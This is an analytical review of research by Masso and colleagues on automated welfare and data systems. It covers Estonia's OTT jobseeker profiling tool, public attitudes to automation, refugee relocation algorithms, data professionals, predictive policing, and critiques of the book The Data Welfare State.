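Different groups were sceptical of different systems. In Germany and Estonia, men and people who knew more about their rights were more sceptical of the child welfare system. Older people in Estonia and Sweden were more sceptical of the police system, while Germans and Swedes with more education were more positive about it. The team speculates that educated people don't expect the police to stop them by mistake. Similar reasoning could help explain the jobseeker result if educated people thought a questionnaire would overlook their particular skills, but the survey didn't cover this.

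Surprisingly, people with more trust in institutions tended to be less positive about the automated system in every scenario, although in the jobseeker scenario the result was not significant in Sweden. People may be more likely to prefer a machine when they don't trust the officials it would replace.

However, the regression compares people who find automation equally suitable, so the trust coefficients leave out any effect trust has by making automation seem more suitable. Suppose each extra point of trust raises suitability by 0.4, and each point of suitability raises the scenario score by 0.3. Trust then adds 0.12 to the score indirectly. If its own coefficient is −0.10, more trusting people are slightly more positive overall. The negative coefficients therefore don't show that a state would gain support for automation by losing its citizens' trust.

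The scenario is an imperfect test of whether people accept OTT, because respondents judged a system with no counsellor and OTT was designed to support counsellors. They might have accepted OTT more readily. The 2026 pilot is closer to the scenario because it removes a compulsory meeting, but it excuses people from counselling, while the software in the scenario assigns them to training.

### How counsellors use it

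Turnbull offers a little evidence from inside the Fund. He lists four participants, two with experience as counsellors and two from IT, but writes that he held three interviews. He interviewed no jobseekers. One counsellor didn't trust OTT at first and relied mostly on her own estimates for the first weeks, but then found that the system recognised many details better. Another participant used the data to prepare for meetings, which made them shorter, but also found it distracting.

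One interviewee said that staff might use the machine to feel confident in their work. When Turnbull asked whether it might relieve them of a feeling of responsibility, she said it could. Because he suggested the idea, her answer is weak evidence that OTT has this effect. The thesis is more useful for a remark about counselling sessions: "The data is not talked about". Many jobseekers may therefore not know that they have a profile.

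### Does the counsellor's decision protect the jobseeker?

The Chancellor's advisers visited two of the Fund's offices in late 2024 and watched ten staff members counsel 18 people. The Chancellor concluded that OTT doesn't breach jobseekers' fundamental rights, mainly because a counsellor always makes the final decision. The advisers saw no sign of discrimination or disproportionate use of data.

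Eighteen sessions are enough to see how counsellors work with the tool, but too few to detect whether it misjudges one group more often than another. If OTT misjudged 10 per cent of Russian speakers and 5 per cent of Estonian speakers, the counsellors would have seen only one or two wrong estimates, and they couldn't have recognised them because nobody yet knew who would find work.

In the letter, the Chancellor recommended that the Fund tell people more clearly, in the jobseekers' section of its website, that it uses an AI model to profile them. People could then think harder about what they enter in their applications, which would make the forecast more relevant. The Chancellor also wrote that they must be able to find out how to challenge choices based on the forecast. This goes some way towards data justice as Linnet Taylor defines it. But Taylor also wants people to be able to refuse,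 and clearer notice doesn't give a jobseeker who needs the Fund's help a way to avoid being profiled.

The Chancellor's reasoning doesn't clearly cover the 2026 pilot, which began nearly a year after the letter. If OTT2's rating alone excuses someone from counselling, no counsellor has made that decision. The letter warns that further duties under the EU's AI Act, including a risk analysis, would apply if the system began making automated decisions. Still, the decision lifts an obligation, and many people will be glad of that. If they can still ask for counselling, a wrong rating may do little harm to those who know they need help. It is worse for someone who doesn't realise their search is going badly, because a counsellor might have noticed at the compulsory meeting. OTT2's updates could catch some of these cases, but the system receives less new information about people with no assigned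 activities.

Even when a counsellor makes the decision, the protection depends on whether they use their own judgement. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Staff could overrule the software, as Estonian counsellors can, but they changed the profile in fewer than one in a hundred cases, according to figures published by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Poland abolished the system in 2019.

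Estonian counsellors seem less deferential. The OECD reports problems of trust with the first OTT, and newer staff were more likely to use it than experienced ones. According to Leinuste, seminars held after the first six months showed that counsellors' knowledge of the tool was patchy. This makes blind acceptance less likely but creates another kind of unfairness. Two people with the same record could get different help because one has a new counsellor who follows the estimate and the other has an experienced one who ignores it. The Fund involved counsellors in designing OTT2 to build trust and encourage use. This should reduce such differences but could also bring Estonia closer to the Polish pattern.

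The Fund could check this with its own records. Counsellors have to give feedback on OTT's estimates, so the Fund should be able to count how often they disagree and how often the jobseeker's later record proves them right. If counsellors almost never disagree, the Chancellor's main safeguard has little effect in practice.

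## What do the joint studies show about power between people and a state that relies on data?

Masso has also interviewed both the people whom data systems sort and the people who build them. For *Understanding power positions in a New Digital Landscape*, Masso and Kasapoglu (2020) asked Syrian refugees and Estonian data experts about algorithms for deciding where refugees should live.

A relocation algorithm matches refugees with places to settle, using their skills and the local demand for labour. One common method is to estimate each person's chance of finding work in each town and choose the arrangement with the highest total. Suppose two towns have room for one refugee each. A nurse has a 60 per cent chance of finding work in the first town and 50 per cent in the second, while a welder's chances are 55 and 20 per cent. Sending the nurse to the first town and the welder to the second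 gives an expected 0.8 jobs (0.60 + 0.20), but the reverse gives 1.05 (0.50 + 0.55). The algorithm therefore sends the nurse to the second town, where her prospects are worse. Having a sister in the first town would not change the result unless somebody had included family ties in the calculation.

### Refugees and experts on relocation

Kasapoglu's doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Imaginaries of Syrian Refugees* (2021), which Masso co-supervised, describes the interviews that two later studies also used. He interviewed 19 Syrians aged 18 to 45 (12 in Istanbul and seven in Estonia). Another member of the research group interviewed 24 data experts in Estonia who developed algorithms or worked with migration data.

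Kasapoglu didn't expect the refugees to know about relocation algorithms, so he began with online advertisements, which they knew from social media. He then showed them pictures and short descriptions of other systems and asked what good or harm these might do. All the refugees used the internet and spoke Turkish or English, so they were probably better able to judge these systems than many other Syrians. The experts knew the technology well but had no experience of being subject to it.

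The refugees saw better job opportunities as a benefit, and those who had been unemployed for a long time raised few objections. The refugees mainly feared that the state would send them wherever employers needed workers, regardless of family, friends, diet or places of worship. Some also feared discrimination, or a move to an intolerant area.

These fears depended on the host country. Estonia had taken in only 206 refugees under the EU's relocation scheme, 88 of whom later left. Refugees there worried about living far from a place of worship or from other Arabic speakers. In Turkey, which hosts 3.6 million Syrians, refugees worried about living only among other refugees and having no contact with local people.

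The refugees didn't raise privacy as a concern, though it features in most academic criticism of such systems. They thought that the state had a duty to collect data and keep the country safe. Kasapoglu suggests that they may have put physical safety first after fleeing a war, or that they may have wanted to show they had nothing to hide. If the second explanation is right, their silence about privacy is a sign of unequal power.

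The experts shared many of the refugees' concerns and stressed that someone must be accountable for decisions. They also worried that the public might blame them for a bad decision. Some pointed out that Estonia had too few refugees to provide the data for an effective algorithm.

Masso and Kasapoglu conclude that one has to examine a "triple agency", meaning what the experts, the data subjects and the algorithm can each do. Authorities choose the goal and experts turn it into code, while refugees can mostly only comply or resist. The algorithm has no intentions of its own, so Kasapoglu treats its apparent power as an extension of the state's. In the nurse's case, the authority exercises that power by choosing the total number of jobs as the goal, and explaining the calculation to her wouldn't change that.

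Kasapoglu suggests that algorithms should propose places and refugees should choose. Celeste, Mohamed and colleagues describe a similar scheme, Re:Match, which moved 78 displaced Ukrainians from Poland to six German municipalities between April and September 2023. Its algorithm took account of the refugees' needs and preferences, and they moved only if they accepted the match. The scheme was small and is described by people involved in it, but it gave refugees a veto that the nurse lacks. How useful a veto is depends on what other options people have.

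Kasapoglu, Masso and Calzati, in *Unpacking Algorithms as Technologies of Power*, also considered police risk scores, recommendation systems and online advertisements. Refugees were generally critical of relocation algorithms and police scores but more relaxed about the commercial systems, perhaps because their own choices online affect what they see. Even so, some supported police risk scores, though they expected the police to target refugees. Kasapoglu calls the refugees' situation a "double security paradox", because they fled for their own safety but the host country sees them as a security threat.

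### The people who build and promote the systems

In *Three Drops of Blood for the Devil*, Männiste and Masso (2020) analysed spring 2018 interviews with 24 Estonian data experts. The experts are probably the same ones as in the refugee studies, since their number and field match and the interviewers asked about refugee resettlement. The title refers to the *kratt*, a servant in Estonian folklore made of hay or household objects. Its owner brings it to life by giving the devil three drops of blood. The Estonian government uses the word as a metaphor for AI.

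Männiste and Masso call these experts "data pioneers" because they develop new tools and spread the ideas behind them. One expert in a public body, for example, went round the organisation explaining what data analysis was and where it could be useful. The concept comes from the media researcher Andreas Hepp, who found that such pioneers tend to be optimistic about technology. The Estonian experts were more cautious, especially those who worked with data about refugees and other marginalised groups.

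Most of them saw efficiency as the main purpose of algorithms, but they also wanted algorithms to serve the social good and be transparent and accountable. However, they mostly took transparency to mean that the decision-maker should understand the system. An official who understands a score can check it, but the person being scored gains little unless the official explains it to them.

The experts also tended to blame discrimination on faulty tools rather than on the developers' values. One expert considered a facial recognition system that produced more false matches for black people than for white people to be poorly made rather than racist. A better tool might make fewer such mistakes, but somebody would still have to decide whom the police should look for.

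Männiste and Masso found that experts in private companies had more freedom to develop new systems than experts in public bodies, and were more inclined to believe that algorithms lead to fairer decisions. The public-sector experts had to follow stricter rules and often struggled to get data. One said an agreement with a bank fell through because the bank feared for its economic interests. The state is therefore not always the stronger party, since companies can refuse to share data that officials want.

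### Four viewpoints among data professionals

*The social imaginaries on governance through data* (Masso, Männiste and Calzati, 2023) draws on interviews with 24 professionals who worked with data on everyday travel, forced migration or digital migration. These interviews also took place in 2018, probably with the same people again, so agreement between these articles isn't independent confirmation.

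The team used Q methodology, in which participants rank statements and researchers group people who ranked them similarly. The 36 statements about data came from policy documents, media coverage and research, and covered the experts' own work, cooperation between institutions, and society as a whole. Equal numbers were negative, positive and neutral. Participants placed each statement on a scale from −5 (complete disagreement) to +5 (complete agreement) and explained their choices.

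The factor analysis in Masso's survey of AI values looked for values that people rate alike. Q methodology looks instead for people who rate alike, starting with the correlation between each pair of rankings. If two people use the same set of scores, and the scores average zero, this is

r = 1 − D / (2S),

where D is the sum of the squared differences between their scores and S is the sum of the squared scores in one ranking. With five statements scored 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, S is 10. Two people who merely swap their top two statements have D = 2, so their correlation is 0.9. Two people with opposite rankings have D = 40 and a correlation of −1. A factor analysis of all the correlations then picks out groups of similar rankings, which the researchers interpret with the help of the interviews.

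They found four viewpoints. The table gives one statement that sets each apart, with its score in that viewpoint's typical ranking.

| Viewpoint | People who define it | Distinctive statement | Score | Score in the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal internationalism and equal access | 3, one each from the public, private and third sectors | Data are like a human right, and everyone should have equal access | +3 | −1 to 0 |
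| Cooperation and disciplinary continuity | 4, in public and third-sector bodies | My institution offers opportunities to develop, and I feel confident with data | −2 | +1 to +3 |
| Self-reflection and organisational data culture | 4, all managers | IT specialists often lack the skills to assess the social consequences of algorithms | +2 | −3 to −1 |
| Awareness of discrimination and protection of privacy | 4, all in private companies | The main threat is to personal data, as people don't know who uses their digital footprints | +3 | −2 to 0 |

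Only 15 of the 24 participants define a viewpoint, with three or four people for each. The method can show that a viewpoint exists but not how common it is among data professionals.

The fourth viewpoint complicates the divide that Männiste and Masso describe. The four people most concerned about privacy and discrimination all work in the private sector, where the earlier article found more confidence in fair algorithms. Perhaps private-sector experts disagree among themselves, or trust their own tools more than the state's. One interviewee with this viewpoint thought an algorithm developed by the police shouldn't be closed and the public should be able to audit it.

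An interviewee from this group also feared that if the state told everyone entitled to a benefit that they could claim it, there wouldn't be enough money to pay them all, because the system assumes that some people won't claim. An agency with linked registers could find many of these people, but that would be of little use to them if the state chose not to contact them for financial reasons.

Masso and colleagues distinguish two ways an organisation can adapt to data. In "enculturation", it comes to see data as the ultimate source of knowledge and progress. In "acculturation", which they favour, it learns to use data while questioning its own practices.

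### Police work at a distance

The police study came out of Critical Understanding of Predictive Policing (CUPP), a project led by Vasilis Galis of the IT University in Denmark. The project covered Denmark, Estonia, Latvia, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom, and its researchers examined how values, technology and organisational politics shape data-driven police work. Galis told NordForsk, the Nordic research funder that supported the project, that new police technologies have political choices built into them. The police also have to choose between developing tools themselves and buying them from companies.

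Predictive policing uses data to estimate where or when crimes will happen, or who will commit them. Masso lists self-reinforcing feedback loops as one of its features. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but the police have recorded 60 offences in one and 40 in the other. If they split 100 patrols 60 to 40 and each patrol records one offence, the next figures will also be 60 and 40. The forecast appears correct only because the records reflect where the police went.

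In *Citizens’ perspectives on platformisation of police work* (2024), Masso, Kasapoglu, Kaun and Galis studied how people in Estonia and Sweden see the platforms on which police combine and analyse data. They used a representative survey of 2,500 people, apparently the Estonian and Swedish parts of the three-country survey that included a facial-recognition scenario. They also ran storytelling exercises with 23 students taking classes focused on critical data studies. Masso says Jüri's story comes from this study.

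In a survey scenario, the researchers decide what happens and respondents react. Storytellers supply the motives and consequences themselves, which can bring up worries the researchers hadn't considered. Few people drafting a questionnaire would ask, for example, whether a police warning could make someone so anxious that he commits a crime to end the suspense. But students in these classes learn to look for problems in data systems, so their stories are a poor guide to what most people imagine.

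The main finding is that people see the new policing tools as "distant technologies". Both citizens and police officers are increasingly removed from how the police use them. An officer may therefore be unable to tell someone who wants to object why their name is on a list.

The team also concludes that automation can widen the gap between citizens and the state when people have little trust in the police. This seems to conflict with *Automation scenarios*, where less trusting people tended to be more positive about automated systems, other things being equal. Both could be true, since dealing with a machine also reduces contact with the state. However, a survey from a single point in time can't establish that automation widens the gap.

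### The argument of *The Data Welfare State*

In their 2025 book on the wider welfare state, Kaun and Masso ask how governments can automate welfare while keeping to values such as equality, justice and care. According to Assem Hemmat, they open each chapter with a short story, set in the past or the future, about citizens and caseworkers who encounter algorithmic systems. They also trace the shared history of welfare and computing through three stages.

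The joint studies describe the "mundanisation" of automation, in which it becomes a routine part of public services. One example is the Swedish municipality of Trelleborg, known for automating decisions on income support. Automation can become routine without broad public support, and few Swedes in the survey by Sundberg and colleagues supported automating such decisions. Masso's research on border control suggests that habit can make people more accepting. People had come to see biometric passports as normal, and exposure to data collection was associated with greater acceptance and less critical scrutiny.

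Staff make this routine possible through work that is easy to overlook. Kaun and Masso write about "digital care work", such as helping people use digital services, and "phatic labour", the small talk and reassurance that keep a relationship going. An agency that counts only the minutes saved on decisions will miss this work and overestimate the gains from automation. Claimants may suffer too if the agency then cuts the staff who help them.

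The book's "paradox of openness and closure" is the tension data professionals face between sharing data to create knowledge and protecting them from threats to privacy, security and economic interests. In the Q study, the first viewpoint emphasises access and the fourth emphasises protection. Removing names doesn't always resolve this tension in a small country. One of Männiste and Masso's experts pointed out that it would be easy to identify a man who had recently completed a doctorate in the arts.

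Kaun and Masso treat citizens' resistance as a political matter and document forms of civic engagement. This shifts attention away from the individual's choice to opt out. The book ends with three conditions for data welfare:

- There must be real welfare. A system that identifies people who need help is of little use if there is no help to give them.
- The focus must be on people. Re:Match came closer to this than a relocation algorithm that considers only jobs.
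- The data infrastructure must be public. Otherwise a company can decide what the state may know, as the bank did when it refused to share its data.

### Assem Hemmat's objections

Assem Hemmat finds the book ambitious and its use of stories inventive, but he objects that Kaun and Masso often don't distinguish between automation, datafication, digitalisation and computation. This is a serious problem for an argument about power, because a claimant can read and dispute a written rule that automatically refuses a benefit, but can't easily do so with a pattern that a model has learned from thousands of cases. Masso's own evidence also supports separating the concepts, since survey responses differed between scenarios and the refugees judged a police score quite differently from an online advertisement.

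He also thinks the paradox of openness and closure replaces a question about how automation works with a more familiar one about who owns data. The experts' complaints about access show that ownership is a real problem, but solving it wouldn't be enough, because a jobseeker could have full control over who sees her data and still not know how to challenge her score.

Another objection is that the book relies on pilots and unfinished systems, so it may really describe a "labified" welfare state, one that is still experimenting. OTT is a counterexample because it is used throughout Estonia. The objection applies more strongly to the studies of attitudes. Refugees judged a relocation algorithm that Estonia did not develop because it had too few refugees, and survey respondents judged invented stories. These studies show what people expect of such systems and fear about them, which may differ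 from how they would respond after living with one.

Assem Hemmat worries that the book romanticises the earlier welfare state, because he thinks data systems may have exposed old failures of bureaucracy rather than caused new ones. The expert's remark about unclaimed benefits supports his view, since people missed out on money long before anyone linked registers. Estonian counsellors also had too little time for their clients before OTT. But "real welfare" can be a standard for the future without describing the past. The condition would be more useful if it specified how much support counts as real and who should decide.

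He finds the book's call for "bold visions" hollow, given its own evidence that people have limited room to act. The three conditions indeed don't specify how citizens could make a government meet them. A refugee can't insist on a public data infrastructure, and an official who wants one may lack the money or the legal power to build it.

He is right to doubt that Estonia, Germany and Sweden can represent the world. Masso and Kasapoglu found that Syrians in Turkey and Estonia feared opposite outcomes from the same kind of algorithm. If people from the same background can have such different fears in two countries, three European welfare states are a weak basis for conclusions about places with few public registers or little welfare to automate.
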